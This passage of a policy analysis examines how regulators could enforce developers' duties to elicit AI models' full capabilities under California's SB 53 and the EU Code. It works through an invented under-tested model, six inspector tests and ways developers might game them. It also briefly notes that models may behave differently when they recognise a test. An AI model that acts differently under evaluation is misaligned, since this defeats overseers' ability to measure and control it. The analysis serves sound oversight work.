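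The wording of the promise determines how much the Attorney General has to prove. Suppose the invented company from earlier sections released its model without fine-tuning it. The model scored 38% with tools and repeated attempts, below the threshold of 50%, but would have scored 55% after fine-tuning.

| Promise in the framework | Did the company break it? | What the Attorney General would have to prove |
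|---|---|---|
| "We will use elicitation methods as appropriate" | Probably not | That no reasonable developer could have considered the testing appropriate |
| "We will match the elicitation available to realistic attackers" | Only if those attackers could fine-tune the model | Who the realistic attackers are and what they can do |
| "We will fine-tune on similar tasks and report the highest score" | Yes | That nobody fine-tuned the model |

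The company whose framework makes the most precise promises is the easiest to sue, even though that framework may describe the best testing. A cautious lawyer would advise the company to replace "will" with "may". The law therefore gives developers an incentive to write vaguely about elicitation, which could make their frameworks less useful to readers.

A developer can also change its promise. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. Suppose a company drops its fine-tuning promise on 1 June, releases a model on 10 June and publishes the new framework on 30 June. The company could argue that it followed its current framework throughout. The Attorney General could reply that it had to comply with its published framework, which still contained the promise when the model came out. The second reading fits the purpose of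 publication better, but the text is ambiguous.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that counts as large, while fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3%. New York's amendment cut its maximum fines tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's total could grow if each skipped test were a separate violation, but what counts as a violation is legally unclear, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

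If a developer that has signed the EU's Code copies the Code's duty of state-of-the-art elicitation into the framework it publishes for California, the state's Attorney General could enforce that duty too. The developer could avoid this by keeping separate documents for the two jurisdictions.

### False accounts of testing

SB 53 forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk, whether or not it has made a promise on the subject. Large developers must also not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The penalty provision names only large developers, so it does not cover a smaller company that breaks the first rule.

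If the invented company wrote that it had "fully elicited" the model, the statement would be false and material, because fine-tuning would have changed the conclusion. The case would be harder if the company wrote only that the model "scored 38%, below our threshold". This would be true, but readers might assume that 38% was the most the model could score. The Attorney General could call the statement misleading because it did not disclose that the testing left out the technique most likely to raise the score.

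The company would have a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable under the circumstances. Sincere belief in a careless test would not be enough. Internal messages could decide the case. The company would struggle to argue good faith if a tester had written that "fine-tuning would probably take us over 50%", but a note that fine-tuning had added nothing to three earlier models would help it.

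A company is safer publishing a test result without describing the elicitation, because the Attorney General then has fewer statements to challenge. It can also redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety if it describes the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. A new elicitation method could easily qualify on either ground.

### How firm developers' promises are

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scores 0% if it does not mention the subject, 25% if it addresses the subject partially, 50% if moderately, 75% if well and in substantial detail, and 100% if its treatment is exemplary. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Overall scores ranged from 8% for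 Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

One criterion covers elicitation directly. To score well, a framework has to justify the claim that the company's methods will reveal at least as much capability as potential attackers could bring out with their resources. It should give details, such as how much computing power the testers use for fine-tuning. The next table shows eight companies' scores on this criterion and three others about capability testing.

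| Developer | Matching attackers' elicitation | Repeating tests regularly | Allowing for improvements after training | Replication by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 75% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 75% | 50% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Meta | 50% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
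| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

Of the four companies not shown, G42 scored 50% on matching attackers, and NVIDIA, Magic and Cohere scored 0%. The median for all 12 companies is 37.5%, about twice the median overall score. Developers are therefore more forthcoming about elicitation than about most other parts of risk management, but five of them make no commitments about it.

A promise can score highly and still be hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% because its framework outlines several elicitation strategies "with nuance and expertise". Anthropic and Microsoft recognise that they need to match realistic attackers and list some methods, but give no quantities. A prosecutor trying to show that either company had made too few attempts or used too little computing power would find no number in its framework to compare with the test records.

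Promises about frequency are much easier to check, because an inspector could catch a missed deadline by looking at the test dates. Naver commits to testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, and Microsoft commits to re-evaluating models at least every six months. But a company could keep Naver's promise by running the same plain prompt every three months, since Naver's framework does not include a commitment to match attackers' methods.

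In the study's group on capability testing, matching attackers counts for 30% of the score, frequency for 25%, and improvements after training and outside replication for 15% each. A fifth criterion, outside review of the methods, makes up the remaining 15%. OpenAI has the best elicitation score but gets 36% for the whole group, compared with 64% for Anthropic, mainly because OpenAI scores zero for frequency. A developer that elicits well once but never repeats the work can miss what better scaffolding adds to the same model a year later.

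A company's reports can also differ from its promises. Meta scored 50% on matching attackers, but the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 comparison found no mention of elicitation techniques by Meta. Google DeepMind had the same score and reported its numbers of attempts in some detail. xAI's framework does not include all of its commitments, because the company has also signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code, which requires state-of-the-art elicitation.

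Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assessed whether frameworks contain commitments, not whether the underlying methods are good or whether companies follow them. The grading also involved judgment, although two other researchers reviewed every score. The team works at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework.

The scores also apply to particular versions. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Anthropic treats the graded policy as voluntary and complies with SB 53 through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. The policy's 75% score for elicitation therefore does not measure what California could enforce, although the rule against misleading statements could cover what the company says about its voluntary policy.

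Two companies revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind had written that red-teaming (attempts to make a model misbehave) would lead it to update its case for a model's safety, but in the new version that case "may be updated if deemed necessary". These changes came before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so fear of its penalties was probably not the only cause.

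### Earlier bills that went further

California came closer to an elicitation duty in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls SB 53, the later law, "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch".

Early versions of SB 1047 exempted a developer from many duties if it could reasonably rule out that its model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to allow for a safety margin and for changes after training, including further training, access to tools or data, removal of safeguards and combination with other software. This list covers most of the elicitation techniques the Code gives as examples. A capability counted as hazardous even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or modified the model to demonstrate it.

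The hypothetical company could not have claimed this exemption by stopping at 38%, because its model exceeded the threshold after fine-tuning on similar tasks, which outside experts could also have done. Comparing the company's work with that of experts was also a stricter test than comparing it with that of typical attackers. But the bill did not specify how much time, money or computing power the experts would have, and the word "reasonably" would have left much open to dispute.

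The version the legislature passed dropped the exemption and required every covered developer to adopt a safety protocol with a testing procedure. The developer had to take reasonable care in evaluating whether the model, or modified copies of it, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol had to describe in detail how the tests assessed the risks from changes after training. This version required developers to consider elicitation and explain it, but set no minimum level of effort.

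Three other provisions of that version dealt with vague promises. The protocol had to state its requirements objectively and specifically enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them and hire an independent auditor every year. A promise of "elicitation as appropriate" would have made a poor protocol under such a law, because no auditor could have told whether the developer had kept it.

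The bill also limited the original developer's responsibility for fine-tuning. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Most attackers could spend far less than $10 million, and the budget in Wei and colleagues' experiment was $24.

New York's original RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, used similar language. It required a developer's protocol to describe in detail a procedure for testing whether misuse, modification, more computing power or combination with other software could increase the risk of critical harm. Those terms cover fine-tuning (modification), longer runs (more computing power) and scaffolding (other software). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The following March, before the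 original text could take effect, an amendment replaced it with a law modeled on California's.

### Who would check the promises in California

*Trust but Verify* (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in November, is the main guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Scott Singer led the writing, and his co-authors include Marta Ziosi, who also co-wrote the memo on the state of the art with Eder and colleagues. The study describes a division of labour in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies verify their claims.

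The argument for this approach is that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. A legislature may entrench a poor method by acting early or leave the public exposed by waiting. AEI likewise argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because prescriptive rules cannot keep up. The token limits described earlier, which quickly became outdated, support this view.

But SB 53 gives the state few ways to verify compliance. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, and expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Office of Emergency Services does receive incident reports and regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. But a summary would rarely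 reveal that testers had left out fine-tuning, and SB 53 gives the office no power like the European Commission's to obtain a model and test it.

The Carnegie study partly concedes this point in concluding that California must strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Until the state does, employees are probably its best source of information on elicitation. A tester knows whether the team asked for another month of testing and whether a manager refused. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but a tester may not regard the failure to use an elicitation technique as one of them.

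Officials also have to decide how detailed frameworks should be, which Singer and colleagues treat as one of the early choices that will shape the law for years. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for failure to publish a "compliant document" as well as for breaking a promise, and could argue that a framework that omits elicitation does not really describe how the company assesses its thresholds. This argument would be strongest against a framework that named its thresholds but gave no indication of how anyone would test for them. A developer would answer that the legislature could have required those details and did not.

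The study may influence these decisions directly because Michael Chen, a co-author, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has joined Anthropic, a company the law regulates.

### Federal proposals

Congress has not set a standard either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three major proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. The level of elicitation would therefore probably depend heavily on how that regulator tests models and what evidence it accepts from developers.

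| Proposal | Main sponsor or status | What it could mean for elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, later revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluations would not by themselves bind developers to a level of effort |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | An advanced model would need approval before release, so the regulator could withhold approval until it was satisfied with the testing |
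| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could see how testers elicit capabilities |

Requiring approval before release would change a developer's incentives most directly. Under SB 53, a company that stops testing early can release its model and wait to see whether anyone objects. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator that doubted a score of 38% could ask for fine-tuning first, and the delay would hurt the company. The regulator would need skilled testers of its own to know when to ask, because without them it might approve a polished report on a weak test.

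The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would give them a financial incentive to discover dangerous tendencies before release, even if no rule specifies how hard they must look. Liability would help less against attackers who misuse a model. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. If Congress passed one of them, a developer that satisfied the federal regulator could still face a penalty in California for breaking its own promise about elicitation.

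## Turning "best effort" into a test an inspector can apply

An inspector needs a way to measure whether a developer tried hard enough to elicit a model's capabilities, so that the judgment doesn't rest only on the developer's own promises. Courts have long faced a similar problem in contract disputes where one company promised another only that it would try.

### Duties to succeed and duties to try

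Lawyers in France and many other countries distinguish an *obligation of result* from an *obligation of means*. A courier who promises to deliver a parcel by Friday has an obligation of result, and breaches it if the parcel arrives on Saturday. A surgeon normally has an obligation of means, which is to use skill and care, and does not breach it merely because the patient fails to recover.

The Principles of International Commercial Contracts, a set of model rules from the intergovernmental body UNIDROIT (2016), make the same distinction. Under article 5.1.4, a party with a duty to achieve a specific result must achieve it, while a party with a "duty of best efforts" must try as hard as "a reasonable person of the same kind in the same circumstances" would. Article 5.1.5 lists factors for deciding which duty a party has, including the contract's wording and price, the risk normally involved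 in achieving the result, and the other party's influence over performance.

These rules do not govern the AI Act or the Code, but their factors help classify the elicitation duty. The requirement in Appendix 3.2 that signatories "will ensure" a state-of-the-art level of elicitation suggests an obligation of result. The AI Office's lack of influence over how a developer runs its tests also suggests this. The risk of failure suggests an obligation of means, since nobody can guarantee that a test has found everything a model can do. The most sensible reading combines the two. A developer must actually reach the required level of effort, so it breaches the duty if it uses outdated methods, even sincerely, but not just because a state-of-the-art search missed a capability.

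Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to use "best efforts" in the part of their post-release monitoring that informs forecasts. These forecasts estimate when a developer will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models. The drafters could have used the same phrase for elicitation but chose firmer wording.

### How courts judge a promise to try

Replacing "reasonable efforts" with "best efforts" may change little. In *Is This Really the Best We Can Do*, Thau (2021) reports that many practising lawyers consider "best efforts" more demanding, but that most American jurisdictions, including New York and Delaware, have rejected that ranking. Courts look mainly at what the party did and why.

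A leading American case arose from the Falstaff brewery's purchase of the Ballantine beer brands in 1972. Falstaff agreed to pay $4 million plus 50 cents for each barrel it sold over six years, and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. A new owner who took control of Falstaff in 1975 cut Ballantine's advertising from $1 million a year to about $115,000 and closed the depot that supplied small shops and bars around New York. By 1977, Ballantine sales had fallen 63% from their 1974 level.

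In *Bloor v Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1978), the trial judge in the federal court for southern New York compared Falstaff with an "average, prudent, comparable" brewer. He expected it to use its own full capabilities, but not to match the industry's giants. Falstaff had closed a depot without studying the likely effect on sales, and had turned down a distributor whose help would have cost it nothing.

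The Second Circuit upheld the ruling in *Bloor v. Falstaff Brewing Corporation* (1979). Falstaff did not have to bankrupt itself, but it could not pursue profit without fair consideration of Ballantine's sales. The seller's side only had to show that Falstaff "simply didn't care" about those sales, not identify the exact steps it should have taken. Falstaff then had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster.

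The same approach would help an AI inspector, who may be able to show that a company ignored an obvious technique but not what score it would have produced. The company would then have to show why the technique would have been useless or too costly. Another part of the ruling is relevant to companies with separate product and safety teams. Falstaff argued that it had treated Ballantine like its own brands. The Second Circuit held that Falstaff had to do at least that, but the promise could require more.

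English courts use the phrase "best endeavours". Blackpool Airport had promised its best endeavours to promote the low-cost services of the airline Jet2, and for four years it accepted flights outside its normal hours. In 2010 it gave seven days' notice that it would stop, because the late flights were losing it money. According to HSF Kramer's *Court of Appeal decision on best endeavours clause* (2012), a law firm's note on the case, the majority ruled that these losses did not excuse the airport, because late flights were essential to Jet2's business.

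One of the judges, Lord Justice Longmore, added that a party who changes an established practice should have to justify the change. By that reasoning, a developer that had fine-tuned its last three models for safety tests would have to justify not fine-tuning the fourth.

The majority thought a court could decide what the promise required in practice even though nobody could define its limits in advance. Lord Justice Lewison dissented because he thought the promise was too open-ended for a court to say where it stopped. HSF Kramer advises companies to name the steps a party must take, or at least set criteria for assessing its efforts. Building Law Monthly's *Best endeavours* says courts will usually enforce such a promise unless its object is too vague or the contract gives no criteria for judging the party's efforts.

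### Too few companies to compare

The judge in the Ballantine case could compare the company with about 40 other brewers in the United States, and he estimated its lost sales from the combined sales of two similar beers, Rheingold and Schaefer. Such comparisons would be harder under the Code. Its drafters expected the rules to bind only 5 to 15 companies, which keep much of their elicitation work secret and would all save money if the usual standard of testing were low. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison, five of eight developers reported no elicitation techniques, so a company that used none could have claimed to be typical.

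Where a contract does not fix the quality of performance, Article 5.1.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles requires work that is "reasonable" and no worse than average. The reasonableness requirement guards against a poor average. But a judge deciding what is reasonable usually looks at what competent people in the business do, and in capability elicitation there are very few such people. An inspector therefore needs tests that depend less on industry custom. One possible comparison is with Falstaff's own capabilities, since the work of a developer's product team shows what the company can get out of a model when it wants to.

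### Six tests for one company

Suppose the company from the opening section tested its model in four rounds. The model scored 22% with plain prompts. Adding tools raised the score to 31%, repeated attempts to 36%, and longer runs with better prompts to 38%. The testers stopped there, below the 50% threshold, but fine-tuning would have raised the score to 55%. The table lists six tests an inspector could apply.

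| Test | What the inspector checks | Result for this company |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed inputs | Staff time and computing power | Pass |
| Shrinking gains | Whether the last round added less than 3 points | Pass |
| Independent team | Whether other testers score higher | Fail, if they can fine-tune the model |
| Later results | Whether outsiders score higher after release | Fail, but only after release |
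| Safety margin | Whether the score plus 15 points reaches the threshold | Model treated as dangerous |
| Disclosure | Whether the company explained why it stopped | No verdict, but the missing fine-tuning is visible |

### Fixed inputs

A rule might require 80 person-days of elicitation and runs of 50 million tokens. The inspector would check these figures against timesheets and computing logs. But a company could meet both requirements without fine-tuning the model, and a less honest company could meet them by assigning its weakest staff and counting the days they spent waiting for computers.

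The regulator could respond by reserving some of the 80 days for each kind of technique, for example 15 for fine-tuning. This fits *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that its model is incapable of dangerous cyberattacks. The template counts fine-tuning on correct examples as evidence that elicitation was adequate.

A regulator could also give more weight to skilled work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, considers asking testers to put in more "quality-weighted" effort than an attacker probably would. It says this is probably too conservative and calls the right amount of effort an open question. Weighting would stop a company from counting a novice's day as equal to an expert's, but the inspector would then have to judge quality, which a rule about inputs was meant to avoid.

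### Stopping when gains shrink

A rule could instead let testers stop once a round adds less than 3 points. The company's rounds added 9, 5 and 2 points, so it complied. If each further round had added half as much as the one before, the score would have levelled off at 40%. That forecast would have been reasonable for more work of the same kind, but it would not have covered gains from fine-tuning.

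A stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a software package that decides when an evaluation has run enough attempts. If a model appears to succeed less than 1% of the time, the package by default makes its stopping criteria five times stricter, because an early stop could miss rare successes. This is sensible, since a model with a 1% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing 50 times in a row. But if the regulator had made the 3-point rule five times stricter, the company would have stopped only two rounds later, at 39.5%.

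A developer can also exploit the definition of a round. In AISI's earlier example, a model starts at 5% with 2 million tokens and gains about 5.4 points each time the budget doubles. Under the 3-point rule, testers who double the budget every round must continue while that pattern lasts, but testers who add 2 million tokens every round can stop at 8 million with a score of about 16%.

The rule would therefore have to fix the size of a round and require testers to try a new kind of technique before stopping. The company would then have had to try fine-tuning, which added 17 points. Even under this rule, testers would miss a method that nobody thought to try, and a developer could try the new technique half-heartedly. A plateau is more convincing if the testers can show that the technique worked as intended, for example that fine-tuning improved the model's performance on practice tasks.

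### An independent team

An inspector could have a second team elicit the same model's capabilities and compare the scores. If the team only repeated the company's four rounds, it would also get 38% and miss the flaw in the company's test. If it could choose its own methods, it would probably try fine-tuning and reach about 55%. The team therefore has to search for the model's best performance itself.

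The company could weaken this test by choosing a friendly team, giving it only three days or refusing to let it fine-tune the model. The best safeguard is for the regulator to choose the team and give it full access. The team should also do its first round of work before seeing the company's methods, so that it doesn't inherit the company's assumptions. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading developers, which could make such access routine.

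A second team of testers is useful even if its score is similar to the first team's. Suppose a model can solve 55 of 100 tasks. The company's testers get it to solve 38, the second team gets it to solve 40, and 32 tasks appear on both lists. Together the teams have found 46 solvable tasks, so 46% is a better lower bound on the model's capability than either score. Biologists estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches, and their method would put the total number of solvable tasks at 38 × 40 ÷ 32, or about 48. But this estimate assumes that the teams miss tasks independently. If neither team fine-tunes the model, both will miss the tasks that require fine-tuning, and the estimate will fall short of 55.

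The same problem arises if a model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* shows that if the model then follows a single strategy, that strategy limits what any number of tests can reveal together. A second team using the same kind of behavioural test might see the same misleading behaviour.

Repeating everything takes a lot of work, so regulators would have to choose models at random or concentrate on those near a threshold. For the rest, independent reviewers could instead, with less work, read the elicitation report and transcripts of individual runs, as *Safety case template for frontier AI* recommends. Reviewers of the invented company's records would notice that nobody had fine-tuned the model, but they could not know that the omission made a 17-point difference.

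### Later results

After release, an inspector could compare the company's score with the best that outsiders achieve. If customers can fine-tune the model, somebody may report 55% within months. This takes little work from the regulator and draws on far more people than any test team, but it cannot prevent harm that occurs before those results arrive.

A developer can look good on this test by making comparison difficult. It could withhold access to fine-tuning, forbid customers to publish test results, or keep its tasks secret so that nobody else can measure the same thing. The regulator could respond by keeping its own fixed set of tasks secret and letting vetted evaluators run them some months after the model's release. Measure 3.5 already provides free access for some outside evaluators.

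One bad result could be an accident, so an inspector can learn more from a company's record across several models. If outsiders beat the company's reported scores by 2, 3 and 17 points, the company should explain the 17-point gap. Gaps of 15, 16 and 17 points would cast doubt on its whole method of testing, and the inspector should allow for its next reported score being much too low.

### A safety margin and how to justify it

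Measure 4.1 requires such an allowance, in the form of a safety margin that must account for under-elicitation, later gains in capability and the chance that safeguards fail. The Code's examples also include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", so a developer's past errors are relevant to its margin. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to give details of the margin. An inspector can therefore check its size, the reasons for it and whether the developer applied it.

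With a 15-point margin, the invented model's 38% becomes 53%, and the company has to treat the model as dangerous. This catches the failure before release without anyone having to fine-tune the model or prove that the testing was poor. Any margin of at least 12 points would have had the same result, but a 10-point margin would have been too small.

The regulator needs a better reason for choosing 15 points than the fact that it catches this model. Suppose the company had fine-tuned five earlier models after similar testing and gained 4, 7, 9, 12 and 14 points. Adding the average gain, about 9 points, would put the new model at 47%, below the threshold, while adding the largest would put it at 52%. If the new model is typical of the earlier ones, it has a one in six chance of gaining more than any of them. To reduce that chance to one in 20, the company would need records from 19 models. Newer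 models may also gain more than older ones, as this one did.

The choice between the average and the largest gain depends on the cost of each error. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost €20 million, and releasing a dangerous model without them would do €500 million of damage on average. The safeguards are then worthwhile if the model has more than a 4% chance of being dangerous. Two of the five earlier models gained at least 12 points, which suggests this one has around a 40% chance of doing the same. A margin meant to leave only a 4% chance of error should be larger than any gain in such a short record, so 15 points is near the bottom of the range a regulator could defend. The damage estimate is the weakest part of this argument, but if the regulator publishes it, the company can at least challenge a specific number.

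For a developer with no useful record, the regulator could start from training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators add a roughly tenfold compute buffer to allow for future improvements made after training. If a tenfold increase in training compute has typically added 15 points on these cyberattack tasks, that buffer also comes to 15 points. The factor of ten is uncertain. Two techniques each worth a fivefold increase in compute would together be worth a 25-fold increase if their effects multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues point out that gains from a single technique are often narrow. They propose measuring how broad the combined gains are and how fast they grow, partly to help design safety buffers.

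A fixed margin has a serious flaw, because a developer can satisfy it by testing less. If the company had stopped after plain prompts, 22% plus 15 points would have given 37%, and the model would have passed. The best reply is to make the margin smaller as testing becomes more thorough. For example, a regulator might require:

- 35 points after plain prompts
- 15 points after tools, repeated attempts and long runs
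- 5 points after competent fine-tuning as well.

The invented model would then count as 57%, 53% or 60%, above the threshold wherever the company stopped. This scheme also gives developers a reason to keep testing. A model that scored 36% after the long runs would count as 51%, above the threshold. If fine-tuning then raised its score only to 39%, it would count as 44%, below the threshold. The company would still have to show that its fine-tuning was competent, because otherwise a token attempt would earn it the 5-point margin.

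The developer also sets its own risk tiers, so it could cancel out a 15-point margin by raising the threshold from 50% to 65%. An inspector should check when the developer chose the threshold and what evidence linked it to real danger. The developer would need a very good explanation for raising the threshold shortly after a high test score.

### Explaining the decision to stop

Disclosure requires the least agreement about how much effort is enough. The developer states what it tried, what it left out and why it stopped. In November 2026 Martino Lena proposed that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers must make judgments that are not purely technical, such as when to stop testing. For each point, developers would describe their decision and the principles behind it. The list could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks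 to monitoring after release.

The proposal's main advantage is that it would make companies easier to compare, though it does not prescribe answers. At present, one company may explain its stopping point while another never mentions it. With a common list, the AI Office could see which company regularly stopped earlier than the others and ask why. Making the list public would also let outsiders challenge choices that a company had presented as technical necessities. A developer may accept a 5% chance of missing a dangerous ability when the public would not, and better measurement alone would not settle that disagreement.

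A developer could comply by writing a sentence such as "we judged further elicitation disproportionate". Existing frameworks can also list methods without explaining why those methods are sufficient. For example, Stelling and colleagues found that G42's framework names prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but gives no evidence that these would match attackers' efforts.

An inspector could make such explanations more informative by requiring a forecast. Before release, the invented company might write that it saw a 10% chance that fine-tuning would add at least 12 points. One such forecast would prove little, but if the company made 20 of them and later tests found gains that large in nine cases instead of about two, the inspector would have good evidence that it was stopping its testing too early. The company also couldn't claim later that it had never considered the possibility.

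### When a later score shows a breach

Suppose outsiders get 63% from the invented model nine months after its release by fine-tuning it and using a scaffold that a university published five months after the release. The 25-point difference does not by itself prove a breach, because the company could not have used the scaffold.

An inspector can separate the two causes by retesting the model using only methods available before release. If fine-tuning without the new scaffold gives 55%, the company could have found 17 more points, and the remaining 8 came from progress. If it gives 41%, most of the later gain depended on the scaffold, and the company's verdict would have been the same even with better work. The inspector should use the same model version, tasks and scoring, and check that the outsiders' training examples did not contain the answers.

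The inspector should also judge cost by the prices of the time, because a search that outsiders can afford now may have been far more expensive nine months ago. Cost would be a weak defence for omitting an ordinary fine-tuning run. The company also had complete control over whether to do one. According to HSF Kramer, the trial judge in the Jet2 case thought that a party with more control over the result had a weaker claim to put its own commercial interests first.

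People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. To limit this bias, the regulator could give reviewers the company's pre-release records, without the later score, and ask whether they would have stopped testing at that point. It could also mix in records from models that turned out to be safe. If most reviewers would have insisted on fine-tuning, the case for a breach does not depend on hindsight.

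The burden of proof could then shift to the company, as it did to Falstaff. Once the inspector had shown that a method available at the time would have changed the verdict, the company would have to justify not using it with a good reason recorded before release, such as a failed trial on a smaller model.

Inspectors can learn almost nothing about testers' effort from some later discoveries. If a model does something harmful once in a million runs, a test of 10,000 runs has a 1% chance of catching it, while millions of users will soon come across it. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million runs without an incident, which would cost $30 million at $10 a run. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* concludes that for harms this rare, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

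A developer may have to act on a later score even when it reflects only progress since the assessment. A developer that had fine-tuned its model, reported 48% and added no margin would have met its elicitation duty. But if a new scaffold then raised the score to 56%, the inspector could fault the developer under Measure 4.1, because the margin is supposed to allow for capability gains after the assessment.
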